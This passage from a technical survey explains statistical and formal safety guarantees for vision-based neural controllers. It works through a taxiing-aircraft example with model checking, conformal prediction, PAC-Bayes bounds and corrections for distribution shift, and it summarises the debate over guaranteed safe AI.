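Their tables are enough to calculate by hand how often the controller steers wrongly when the plane is on the centerline and pointing straight ahead. The network classifies a centered plane as centered 84.2% of the time, as right of the line 14.8% and as left of it 1.0%. The most common harmful error is getting the offset right but misreading the heading as left, which makes the controller steer right and has a probability of 0.842 × 0.304 = 25.6%. Other combinations bring the total chance of wrongly steering right to 26.6%, and the chance of wrongly steering left is 12.1%.

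After a wrong right turn, the plane is right of the line and pointing right. From there, the controller wrongly goes straight 19.9% of the time, which takes the plane to the far right. It then makes the same mistake 17.2% of the time, which takes the plane off the taxiway. The chance of this path is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. The corresponding path on the left adds less than 0.01%, so the chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps is about 0.9%.

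A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up all such paths. It handled up to 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, because its work doesn't depend on the size of the network or the images. Margins of error were much harder to compute. Within two hours, the team could compute them for at most four steps, and only by leaving out errors that never occurred in the data. Those errors may still be possible. The network put none of the 629 far-right images on the left, for example, but by the zero-failure rule the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%. In the one case where the team could compare results with and without such errors, they hardly differed.

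Besides the fixed distribution of images that the team explicitly assumes, the calculation requires errors to be independent. The model draws a new error at every step, regardless of the previous picture. But a shadow that makes the network misread a straight heading will still be there in the next picture. The chance of misreading a straight heading as left three times in a row is 2.8% if the errors are independent, but up to 30.4% if one lasting cause produces them all. The proof by Katz and colleagues avoids this problem by allowing the worst generated picture at every step, including the same bad picture repeatedly. However, it doesn't give the probability of a failure. The 2023 preprint by Păsăreanu and colleagues lists no sponsor, but Boeing developed the taxiing system for the DARPA program.

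### Newer camera models

Samuel Akinwande and two Stanford colleagues improved the camera substitute in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. The two extra numbers in the older generator have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell what weather their limits of ±0.8 correspond to. The new model instead takes physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a reader can see which conditions the proof covers. On taxiing pictures it hadn't trained on, a model with 50,000 weights had a smaller average pixel error than the original generator with 2.76 million (0.037 against 0.041, on the same scale). The team didn't repeat the taxiing proof with the new model.

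The team also ran proofs for a second task, in which a car must brake before it hits an obstacle. Earlier work had divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. The new procedure decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. But this complete result is for the least realistic pictures, which come from the older generator and score only 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The new model scores 0.713 on the same gray pictures. For color pictures, the team used a new model that scores 0.823 and had decided about 82% of the cells.

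The variation in the pictures also makes these proofs worth having. A deterministic model, such as the one in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), gives exactly one picture for each position, which makes verification easier but leaves out changes in lighting and weather. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses a program to predict from recent pictures how likely a vehicle is to stay safe and calibrates that probability on data, which avoids modeling the camera and the motion for a proof.

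### Checking the model against the field

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. They trained and evaluated it on simulated pictures, as Katz and colleagues did. Checking how well the model matches the camera therefore requires testing it against real photographs.

Suppose a team takes 299 new photographs at an airfield, at randomly chosen positions and times, and none falls outside the image model. By the zero-failure rule, at most 1% of photographs from that source fall outside it, at 95% confidence. The team needs a definition of "outside" before it can count. A real photograph will almost never match a generated picture exactly, so the team might count it as inside if it is within distance 1 of some generated picture. The proof would then also have to cover every picture within that distance of a generated one. Katz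 and colleagues left this extension to future work.

A bound of 1% per picture is weak for a whole run. In the taxiing proof the controller updates its steering once a second, so a 16-second run uses 16 pictures, and the chance that at least one falls outside the model could be as high as 16%. For a five-minute taxi with 300 pictures, the per-picture bound gives no useful limit. Counting whole runs works better. If 299 independent runs contain no picture outside the model, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of all runs do, and the proof applies to the rest if the motion equations are also right.

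The team could have got a similar number without a proof, by letting the network steer in 299 real runs and counting failures. The proof still saves work, because engineers who retrain the network need a new proof but no new photographs. It also lets a pilot taxi the plane while the camera records, so nobody has to trust the network during the test. However, the pilot's runs have to include the positions that the network would steer into, or the 1% won't apply to the pictures the network would see.

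The 1% in the combined claim also holds only for the airfield, season and camera used for the photographs. An opponent can deliberately create a picture outside the model, however rare such pictures are in the sample.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) developed such a check for error-rate tables in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. Their table holds a range for each error rate instead of a single value, and the model checker uses the worst rates within those ranges. They then use data from the new environment to compute the probability that the error rates there lie within the table's ranges.

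A simplified version with the taxiing data shows how much new data this takes. The network misread 2,139 of 7,035 straight headings as left, which gives a 95% range of 29.3% to 31.5%. If it made 240 such errors in 500 images (48%) at a new airfield, the probability that its true rate there lies in that range would be almost zero. If it made 152 (30.4%, the same rate as before), the probability would still be only about 40%, because 500 images are too few to estimate the rate that precisely. A low probability can therefore mean that the environment has changed or that there are too few images.

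Peper and colleagues recommend using the median to summarize all positions in one figure, because positions with little data would make the minimum too low. Up to half of the positions can then fit the old table worse than the median, and the vehicle might spend much of its time in those positions. In trials on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car on a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

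The equations of motion need checking too. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, bound the difference between simple equations and a detailed simulator for every state, including states without data. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to simulators with random variation. Both papers use the simulator in place of the real vehicle, so neither bounds the difference between the two.

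A verified controller can still fail in the real environment. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) tested only controllers that had passed verification, using a real cart that balances a pole. One controller, trained by standard deep reinforcement learning, was severely unstable at 100 updates a second. Controllers that added a learned correction to a conventional one also transferred poorly, mainly because the conventional part relied on a model that didn't match the hardware. Controllers trained by a different method did better. All of them had equally valid proofs, so an engineer couldn't have used the proofs to predict which ones would work on the real cart.

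### Guaranteed safe AI

The taxiing proof combines a model of the environment, a requirement and a verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes basing the safety of AI systems in general on the same three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide such guarantees, to standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure.

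Critics mostly attack the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough models and data about starting conditions to prove strong claims about the real world. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* made the same point about biology. He estimated that the models some proposals need would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and noted that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. He welcomed verified software but didn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

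Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He drew a different conclusion because he expects that within a decade adversaries will be much more powerful and AI systems much better at mathematics. For self-driving cars, he wants formal models at every level, from chips to traffic, and machine-checkable certificates. The talk *Provably Safe AI* offers a small success as evidence. Researchers extracted the method a network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

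The addition example works because its environment consists of numbers, which have an exact definition. Better mathematical AI would find proofs faster and for larger systems, but it wouldn't show that a generator's pictures include what a camera will photograph on a wet evening, which is the step Dickson objects to. More powerful adversaries make worst-case proofs more valuable, but they can also look for situations that the model of the environment leaves out.

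Defenders need to assume that someone can write a model wide enough to contain what the real environment does and narrow enough that the requirement can still be proved. This is a weaker condition than the accuracy Dickson demands. A model that lets the wind push the aircraft sideways by up to 0.3 meters a second covers every gust within that limit without predicting any of them or including a complete physics of air. So the lack of complete scientific rules doesn't settle the dispute by itself. But if the model is widened to allow strong enough gusts, no controller can keep the plane on the runway, and the proof fails.

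Critics assume that nobody can check the model as closely as the claim requires, but whether that is true depends on the claim. Showing that at most 1% of taxi runs fall outside the model takes 299 runs without an exception, which a team could do in a few months. Showing the same at civil aviation's level of one in a billion would take about three billion. The critics seem to be right about claims that strong when they concern cameras, weather or living cells, unless physical knowledge can replace most of the sampling. This is plausible for the motion of wheels on dry pavement, but much less so for what a runway looks like.

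The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* also proposed that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as unapproved drugs are. Drug regulators, however, accept bounds from clinical trials on a sample of patients. If defenders would accept such bounds, they are asking for less than a proof about the world, and much of Dickson's objection no longer applies.

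## Conformal and PAC-Bayes bounds when deployment matches the data

Statistical bounds can be computed from a sample of labeled data without a model of the camera, the weather or the aircraft, provided that future cases come from the same source as the sample. Under that assumption, some of these bounds are exact and easy to prove, but they are also easy to overinterpret.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

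Conformal prediction turns a single estimate into a range that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. (For a classifier, it gives a set of labels instead.) Engineers mostly use a version called split conformal prediction, which keeps the training data apart from the data that sets the width of the range. For the taxiing network's estimate of the offset from the centerline, it works as follows:

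1. Engineers finish training the network and stop changing its weights.
2. They collect 99 calibration images that the network has never seen, each with the aircraft's true offset.
3. For each image they compute a score, the distance in meters between the estimated and the true offset.
4. They choose an allowed miss rate, say 10%, and sort the scores. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 2.4 meters (an invented figure).
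5. For each new picture, the system reports the network's estimate plus or minus 2.4 meters. If the network puts the plane 0.5 meters right of the line, the interval runs from 1.9 meters left to 2.9 meters right.

The general rule uses the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration images and α is the allowed miss rate. With eight images and a 10% miss rate, that is the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the interval must be infinitely wide. A finite interval requires at least 99 images for a 1% miss rate and at least 999 for 0.1%.

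### Why the interval covers the truth

If the true offset for a new image were known, the image could be scored along with the 99 calibration images, giving 100 scores. If the images are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100.

If the new score is among the 90 smallest, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it is smaller than the threshold. If it ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, so it is larger than the threshold. The network's error on the new image is therefore within the threshold, and the true offset within the interval, with probability exactly 90%. Ties between scores can only raise this probability. For any n, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1/(n + 1) higher.

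The coverage proof uses no property of the network. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that coverage holds even if the scores are random noise, but the prediction sets are then too large to be useful. The taxiing aircraft's interval of plus or minus 2.4 meters has a milder form of this problem. Boeing wants the plane within 1.5 meters of the centerline, and an interval that wide can't confirm that it is, even when the network's estimate is zero.

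A better score can narrow the intervals where the task is easy. Suppose the network also outputs a rough estimate of its own uncertainty, and engineers divide each error by that estimate before sorting. If the threshold is 2, a clear picture with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets an interval of plus or minus 1 meter, and a dim one with an uncertainty of 2 gets plus or minus 4 meters. The average coverage is still 90%, even if the uncertainty estimates are poor.

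Aerospace researchers have begun to use conformal prediction on camera systems. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, a team that includes Airbus staff, applied it to networks that find the runway in pictures taken during landing (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025). The network draws a box around the runway, and the conformal step widens the box. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) starts from the same ranking argument for estimates of a spacecraft's position and orientation.

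### Three different coverage claims

"The interval has 90% coverage" can mean three things, and the proof establishes only the first.

| Claim | What varies | Value with 99 images and the 90th smallest score |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | The calibration set and the new image | 90% |
| Coverage for the calibration set in hand | The new image only | Differs between sets: mean 90%, standard deviation 3 points |
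| Coverage for a given kind of input | The calibration set and the new image, among images of that kind | No lower limit: could be 0% for a rare kind |

*Average coverage* is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. If 1,000 teams each collected their own 99 images and then took one new picture, about 900 of them would get an interval containing the true offset.

A squadron calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of pictures, so the coverage it gets is the *coverage for the calibration set in hand*. If that set happens to contain few difficult images, the threshold is too small and coverage is below 90%. If the images are independent draws and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration images, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard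 deviation of 0.03. About 6% of calibration sets give a coverage below 85%.

More images reduce the variation in coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000, which typically gives a coverage between 88% and 92%. A squadron with only 99 images can choose a higher threshold instead. If it uses the 95th smallest score, the chance that its coverage is below 90% falls to 2.5%. This gives the squadron a confidence level for its own threshold, but the intervals are wider.

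*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that this second claim, about coverage for a given calibration set, needs independent draws. Exchangeability is enough for the first. Suppose an archive holds 100 images. A team puts them in random order, calibrates on the first 99 and tests on the last. The images are exchangeable, so the average coverage is 90%. But the first 99 images determine which one is left, so the coverage for a given calibration set is either 0% or 100%.

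*Coverage for a given kind of input* matters most to a pilot, and average coverage can hide very poor results for some kinds. Angelopoulos and Bates describe two groups, one with 90% of the cases and the other with 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the truth in the large group and never in the small one, average coverage is 90%. On a taxiway, the small group could be the images that show the plane's shadow. Every interval computed during a sunny afternoon hour would then be wrong, even though the reported 90% coverage would still be correct.

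### Why no method covers every input

Having 90% coverage for every possible picture would be better, but no useful method can provide it without assumptions about how pictures relate to positions. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) builds on their proofs.

A picture specified down to the last pixel value will almost certainly not appear among 99 calibration images from the real airfield. An imaginary airfield could be identical except that, one time in a million, the camera produces exactly this picture while the plane is 7 meters left of the line. A sample of 99 images from the imaginary airfield has less than a 0.01% chance of including the picture, so the two airfields almost always produce the same data.

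A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every picture at every airfield must do so at the imaginary one, so its interval for the special picture must include "7 meters left" at least 90% of the time there. Because the method can't distinguish the two airfields, its interval for that picture must also include "7 meters left" at least 89.99% of the time at the real one. The same argument applies to any other position and any other picture, so the interval must include each possible position on the pavement about 90% of the time, whatever the picture shows. For a quantity without natural limits, the interval has infinite expected length.

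An engineer could reasonably rule out the imaginary airfield by assuming that nearly identical pictures come from nearly identical positions. Under smoothness assumptions of this kind, some methods approach 90% coverage for every input as the amount of data grows. However, the calibration data cannot confirm the assumption for every input. Test planners make a similar assumption when they interpolate between tested hours of the day.

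Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker goal: coverage for every subgroup above a certain size, without naming the subgroups in advance. A crude way to get 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the images is to ask for 99% coverage on average. At most 1% of all images are then misses, so even if every miss falls in the same subgroup, its miss rate is at most 10%. With 99 calibration images, this means using the largest score as the threshold. The team proved that no method that works for all distributions can produce substantially shorter intervals on average than this crude approach.

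### Separate thresholds for known conditions

Coverage is easy to guarantee for a few named groups if engineers choose the groups before looking at the calibration scores and compute a separate threshold for each from its own images. With 99 images without a shadow and 99 with one, the thresholds might be 1.8 and 5 meters (invented figures). Each group then has 90% average coverage. An operator would also see a much wider interval whenever the shadow appears, which is a useful warning.

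The system must be able to recognize the groups during use. The time of day is easy to recognize, but a group such as "pictures with skid marks" needs a reliable detector. The guarantee within a group is again only an average, so the shadow group may include pictures of wet pavement on which the interval is nearly always wrong.

Finer groups also need more data. Covering the 729 combinations of simulator settings with 99 images each would take 72,171 labeled images. At a 10% miss rate, a group with fewer than nine images, including one with none, gets an infinitely wide interval, which is unusable but not misleading.

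### What "probably approximately correct" means

A claim about the calibration set in hand has two separate margins. Such claims are usually called probably approximately correct, or PAC, a name that comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's theory of learning (1984). A result is PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the error is at most some small amount ε. "Approximately" refers to ε, the share of future cases that may still go wrong, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that an unlucky sample makes the claim false. For the threshold at the 95th smallest score, ε = 10% and δ = 2.5%.

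In the zero-failure rule, reducing ε by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials, while reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% takes less than twice as many. The number of trials also depends on the method. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) used their *SAVER* toolbox to test whether a small network's output stays inside a given region for 99.9% of random inputs, with 99.9% confidence. One of their formulas required 3,800,452 samples because it estimates the whole distribution of distances from the region's edge to within a tenth of a percentage point. The other required 12,510 because it uses only the worst sample. If no sample leaves the region, the zero-failure rule supports the same claim with 6,905 samples.

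The user of the toolbox has to provide the distribution of inputs. One demonstration adds noise to a network's input and computes where an aircraft ends up. The resulting probability applies to that noise. To cover rain or a shadow, someone would have to write down or sample a distribution for it.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

Both conformal prediction and a held-out test use data that played no part in training. PAC-Bayes bounds can use the training data itself. A network's error on its training images is usually too optimistic, because training adjusted the weights to fit those images. The bound adds a penalty for how much the training data influenced the weights. David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s, and a widely used later version is

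kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Here n is the number of training images, which must be independent draws from one source, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. This version needs each error to lie between 0 and 1, so for the taxiing network the error could be 1 if an estimate is more than 1.5 meters off and 0 otherwise.

P and Q are probability distributions over the network's possible weights. Engineers must choose P, the prior, without looking at the n images. It is typically spread around the weights the network had before training. Q, the posterior, is the distribution they choose after training, and it is often spread more narrowly around the trained weights. The bound applies to a network that draws new weights from Q for every image, and both error rates are averages over those draws.

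KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average, over weights drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how much more likely those weights are under Q than under P. If P and Q are bell curves of the same width, each weight that moved by one standard deviation adds one half, so a KL of 500 corresponds to 1,000 weights that each moved this far, with the rest unmoved. Picking one network after seeing the data, from M candidates equally likely under P, gives a KL of ln M, so a KL of 500 also corresponds to a choice among about 10^217 networks.

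The small kl on the left is the same measure applied to two error rates, a and b:

kl(a‖b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

A PAC-Bayes bound limits how far the true error can lie from the training error. It uses a measure of the gap that is zero when the two error rates are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the training error is 0.02, n is 10,000, KL is 500 and δ is 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) is ln 4,000, or 8.3, and the right-hand side is 508.3/10,000, or 0.0508. A true error of 0.10 would give kl(0.02‖0.10) = 0.0513, which is slightly more than the bound allows, so the upper limit on the true error is just below 0.10. With 95% confidence, a network with 2% training error makes errors on fewer than 10% of new pictures from the same source.

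| KL(Q‖P) | Upper bound on the true error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 45% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

All four rows use the same training error, n and δ. Almost all of the penalty comes from the KL term. If each of the taxiing network's two million weights moved by one standard deviation in training, the KL would be about a million, and the upper bound on the true error would be practically 100%.

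For comparison, if a team held out 10,000 images and the finished network got 2% of them wrong, the ordinary test bound would be about 2.25%. The PAC-Bayes bound is much looser, so the test bound is normally the better choice for a team with enough labeled data for a large held-out set. PAC-Bayes makes more sense when labeled data are too scarce to set aside. It also holds for every choice of Q at once, so engineers can train the network to minimize the bound itself.

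### Bounds for real networks

For many years, bounds of this kind were vacuous for networks of practical size, meaning that they came out above 100% and so guaranteed nothing. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training images. They trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then replaced each trained weight with a random one and widened the spread of the random values as far as they could without raising the error much, since a wider Q lies closer to P. For a network with about 471,000 weights, the bound was 16%, and the randomized network's error on test images was about 3%.

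This was a theoretical breakthrough but a weak guarantee, because the task was very easy and the bound was about five times the measured error.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained some of the tightest later bounds in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They compressed trained networks into short codes, which keeps the KL small. Their bound on the error rate was about 58% for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs. When they used part of the training images to choose P and computed the bound on the rest, it fell to about 17% for CIFAR-10 and about 41% for ImageNet. Ordinary networks have error rates well under 10% on CIFAR-10 and around 20% on ImageNet.

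The tighter figures come close to being a held-out test, because the images that shaped P no longer count toward n. That doesn't make them wrong, but it weakens the case for PAC-Bayes as a certificate for a finished network. (Other researchers have derived related bounds for language models.)

### Robots in "new" environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied the same mathematics to robot controllers. They replaced each training image with a training environment, such as a particular arrangement of obstacles, and each image error with a loss between 0 and 1, such as whether the robot collided. Here n is the number of environments, so a robot that takes a million pictures in 20 rooms has n = 20.

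Suppose a controller trained in 1,000 simulated obstacle courses crashes in 5% of them. If the KL divergence is 20 and δ = 0.05 (all figures are invented), the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes bound is 0.027. With 95% confidence, the controller's true crash rate in new courses from the same distribution is therefore below about 12%.

A "new" course here is one the robot hasn't encountered, drawn from the same distribution as the training courses. If a program places cylinders at random in a room, the bound covers the next random placement, but not a room with a glass door, a moving person or twice as many cylinders.

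The bound is still stronger than it may appear, because it covers whole runs, including every image the robot's own movements produce. The team tested the approach in simulation on obstacle avoidance and grasping, and flew a small drone through physical obstacle courses. A bound from simulated courses applies to physical ones only if the physical courses can be treated as draws from the same distribution.

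### Counting whole runs

A conformal interval for one picture gives no guarantee for a whole run, because the small risks at each step add up. Scarbro and colleagues bound the total risk for a shielded robot that always knows its true position. If the shield limits the risk at each step to λ and always leaves the robot at least one allowed action, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n, which is 26% for λ = 1% and 30 steps.

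Engineers can avoid this sum by treating each run as one data point. They record 99 runs, take the largest error in each run as its score, and use the 90th smallest score as the threshold. With probability 90%, every error in a new run is within the threshold if the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) certified a complete controller this way in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*. A safety filter lets the ordinary controller drive until the next step looks dangerous, then hands over to a backup. Their filter is learned and estimates how much safety margin the backup could keep. In their simulated task, a car has to overtake one vehicle while another comes toward it.

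In the first stage, they used conformal prediction to measure how much the filter overestimates the margin, then subtracted that amount from its estimates so that the backup takes over earlier. The ordinary controller alone crashed or left the road in 23 of 50 trials. With five separately trained filters used one at a time, the number ranged from 1 to 11, and with all five working together it was 2.

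The filter with the largest correction was the worst of the five, although stricter settings should have steadily reduced failures. The researchers suspect that 50 trials were too few to show the trend and that earlier handovers put the backup in situations that were rare in its training. The new thresholds had changed which situations the car encountered, so the calibration data no longer matched them.

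They therefore added a second stage, which treats the complete controller as a fixed system. They run it from N randomly drawn starting points, count the k runs that fail, and state that the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. These runs include the effects of the handovers, so the mismatch from the first stage disappears. The five filters together failed in 2 of 50 runs, which gives Beta(48, 3), with a mean of 94%.

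Conformal prediction requires the user to choose the miss rate before seeing the data, but in their proof, Tabbara and colleagues calculate it from the number of failures they observed. This can make the average claim too optimistic. If a controller is safe in 90% of runs and many teams each run it ten times, about 35% of the teams would see no failures. The formula would give those teams a safety probability of at least 10/11, or 91%.

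The lower tail of the same distribution gives a valid bound if the runs are independent. Its 5% point is the lower confidence limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 for counts of successes. With 2 failures in 50 runs, the controller is safe in at least 87.9% of runs, at 95% confidence. With no failures, the limit reduces to the zero-failure rule. The certificate is therefore best understood as an operational test with a correct margin of error, and the conformal reasoning adds nothing to the final number.

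The bound applies to the starting points that the simulator draws, sampling every position and speed uniformly between fixed limits. In each run, the two other vehicles keep their initial speed and lane, so no trial includes another driver braking or swerving.

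## Statistical bounds when deployment differs from the data

If a squadron calibrates its conformal intervals in summer and keeps using them into winter, the new pictures are no longer exchangeable with the calibration pictures. The coverage proof doesn't apply, and the true coverage could be anything. Statisticians have proposed several repairs. Each replaces exchangeability with another assumption about how deployment relates to the data, and no repair can work without one.

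### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a team has 1,000 labeled taxiway pictures, none of which shows firefighting foam. At a new base, a plane's camera takes a picture in which foam hides the centerline. The plane could be 1 meter left of the line or 4 meters right of it, and the new picture and all 1,000 labeled pictures would be the same in either case.

Any method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must treat them alike. The imaginary airfield argument, which ruled out guaranteed coverage for every input, therefore applies here too. To guarantee 90% coverage in every such world, the set must include each position on the pavement at least 90% of the time, so the pilot learns almost nothing from it.

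The real and imaginary airfields produced almost the same data, whereas these two worlds produce exactly the same data, so a million more pictures without foam would not distinguish them. Somebody has to rule out one of the worlds on other grounds to get a useful interval.

### Reweighting the calibration data

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between an input and its true answer does not. Engineers can then correct for the change by giving each calibration image a weight equal to how many times more common that kind of image is in deployment than in the data.

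Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration images (5%) show the taxiway at night, and the squadron moves to a base where half its taxiing is at night. Each night image gets a weight of 50%/5% = 10, and each day image gets 50%/95%, or about 0.53. The engineers sort the errors as before, but instead of counting images, they add up weights until they reach 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new picture's weight, with its error treated as infinitely large.

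Suppose 79 of the 950 day images and 20 of the 50 night images have errors above 1.5 meters (invented figures). Without weights, the threshold is the 901st smallest error, which is 1.5 meters. At the new base the intervals would miss in about 8% of day images and 40% of night images, or 24% overall, instead of the promised 10%. With weights, the total for a new night image is 1,010, and the images above the threshold can have a combined weight of at most 91. If 38 day images and 7 night images have errors above 2.6 meters, their combined weight is 90, and the threshold rises to about 2.6 meters. The miss rate at the new base is then about 9% overall but still 14% for night images, because the guarantee covers only the average over the new mix.

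Unequal weights also make the threshold less precise, because a few night images largely determine it. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 190, so the 1,000 images give roughly the precision of 190 equally weighted ones. Coverage therefore varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points instead of 1.

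If the calibration data contain no night images because nobody taxied at night, the weight for a night picture is 50% divided by zero. The new picture outweighs all the calibration images, and the method returns the whole output range, which is every position on the pavement. With 1,000 images and a 10% miss rate, the method also returns the whole range for a night picture when nights make up less than about 0.45% of the data's source, because the picture's weight exceeds a tenth of the total. This at least makes the missing data obvious, whereas the unweighted method would still have reported 1.5 meters.

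When conditions change from day to night, setting a separate threshold for each is simpler than reweighting, and 50 night images are enough to set the night threshold. Reweighting is more useful for gradual changes, such as a lower sun, where there are no natural groups. For these changes, engineers can train a classifier to distinguish unlabeled images taken at the new base from the calibration images, and convert its odds into weights.

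Estimated weights may be wrong. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, allow for this by giving each weight a lower and an upper limit and computing the least favorable result within those limits. Their method produces a band of probabilities instead of an interval. Suppose the squadron knows only that between 30% and 70% of its taxiing will be at night. Night weights then lie between 6 and 14, and day weights between 0.32 and 0.74. For the invented errors, with all images in one group, their formula puts the chance of an error of at most 1.5 meters between about 56% and 88%.

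A direct calculation for every mix from 30% to 70% gives a narrower range, 70% to 82%. The band is wider because the limits apply to each image separately, which allows combinations of weights that no real mix would produce. Jonkers and Ziegel's guarantee also depends on the limits containing the true weights. If the limits contain them with 95% confidence, the band contains a correctly calibrated prediction with the same confidence.

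Reweighting the old pictures, even with exact weights, doesn't correct for a change in the relationship between pictures and positions. For example, if a mechanic remounts the camera a few degrees to one side, the same picture corresponds to a different position.

### A budget for the shift

Another approach limits the size of the change without specifying what changes. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. One such event is that the interval contains the true offset. If its probability is 95% under the distribution that produced the data, it is at least 90% under any deployment distribution within a distance of 0.05. In general, if the distance is at most ε, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε, where α is the miss rate used in calibration.

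To guarantee 90% after the shift, engineers therefore calibrate for a lower miss rate. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact correction for a finite sample. For 1,000 calibration images, the correction is as follows.

| Largest allowed shift ε | Miss rate used in calibration | Threshold among the 1,000 sorted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 901st |
| 0.02 | 8% | 921st |
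| 0.05 | 5% | 951st |
| 0.09 | 1% | 991st |
| 0.10 | 0% | None, so the interval is the whole output range |

The budget allows even for unlisted conditions if they are rare. If foam appears in at most 5% of pictures and everything else stays the same, the distance is at most 0.05, and coverage is still at least 90% overall. But the interval could be wrong for every picture with foam.

The budget gives an unnecessarily wide bound when engineers understand the change. Moving from 5% night taxiing to 50% puts a distance of 0.45 between the two distributions of pictures. With a budget that large, the bound is the whole output range, while reweighting gave 2.6 meters. The bound is so wide because it must cover the possibility that every case that moved becomes a miss, and it doesn't use the engineers' existing measurements of the network at night.

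Engineers need a smaller budget if they apply it to the network's errors instead of the pictures. Snow on the grass beside the taxiway changes every picture but uses none of the budget if the errors stay the same.

Total variation counts any change in an error as a complete change, however small. A slightly bent camera mount might add up to 0.2 meters to every error, which could put the old and new error distributions very far apart in total variation. Rahaman and colleagues also describe a two-part budget, from earlier work by Aolaritei and colleagues, that separates small changes from large ones. If every error may grow by up to 0.2 meters and a further 3% of cases may change arbitrarily, the threshold with 1,000 images is the 932nd smallest error plus 0.2 meters.

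All these formulas take the size of the shift as given. A team could estimate it using labeled pictures from the new base, but 99 such pictures would also be enough to recalibrate without a budget. A budget is therefore mainly useful when the team has few or no labeled pictures.

Unlabeled pictures can show that two distributions differ, but it is harder to use them to show that the difference is small. If a classifier can tell old pictures from new ones with 60% accuracy, when half are old and half new, the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.20. But the guarantee needs an upper limit on that distance, and a classifier that fails to tell the pictures apart doesn't provide one, since a better classifier might succeed. If a person looks through 59 independent pictures from the new base and finds nothing that the calibration data lack, the zero-failure rule limits such novelties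 to less than 5% of pictures there. This limit covers only differences that a person would notice, and a network may react to others.

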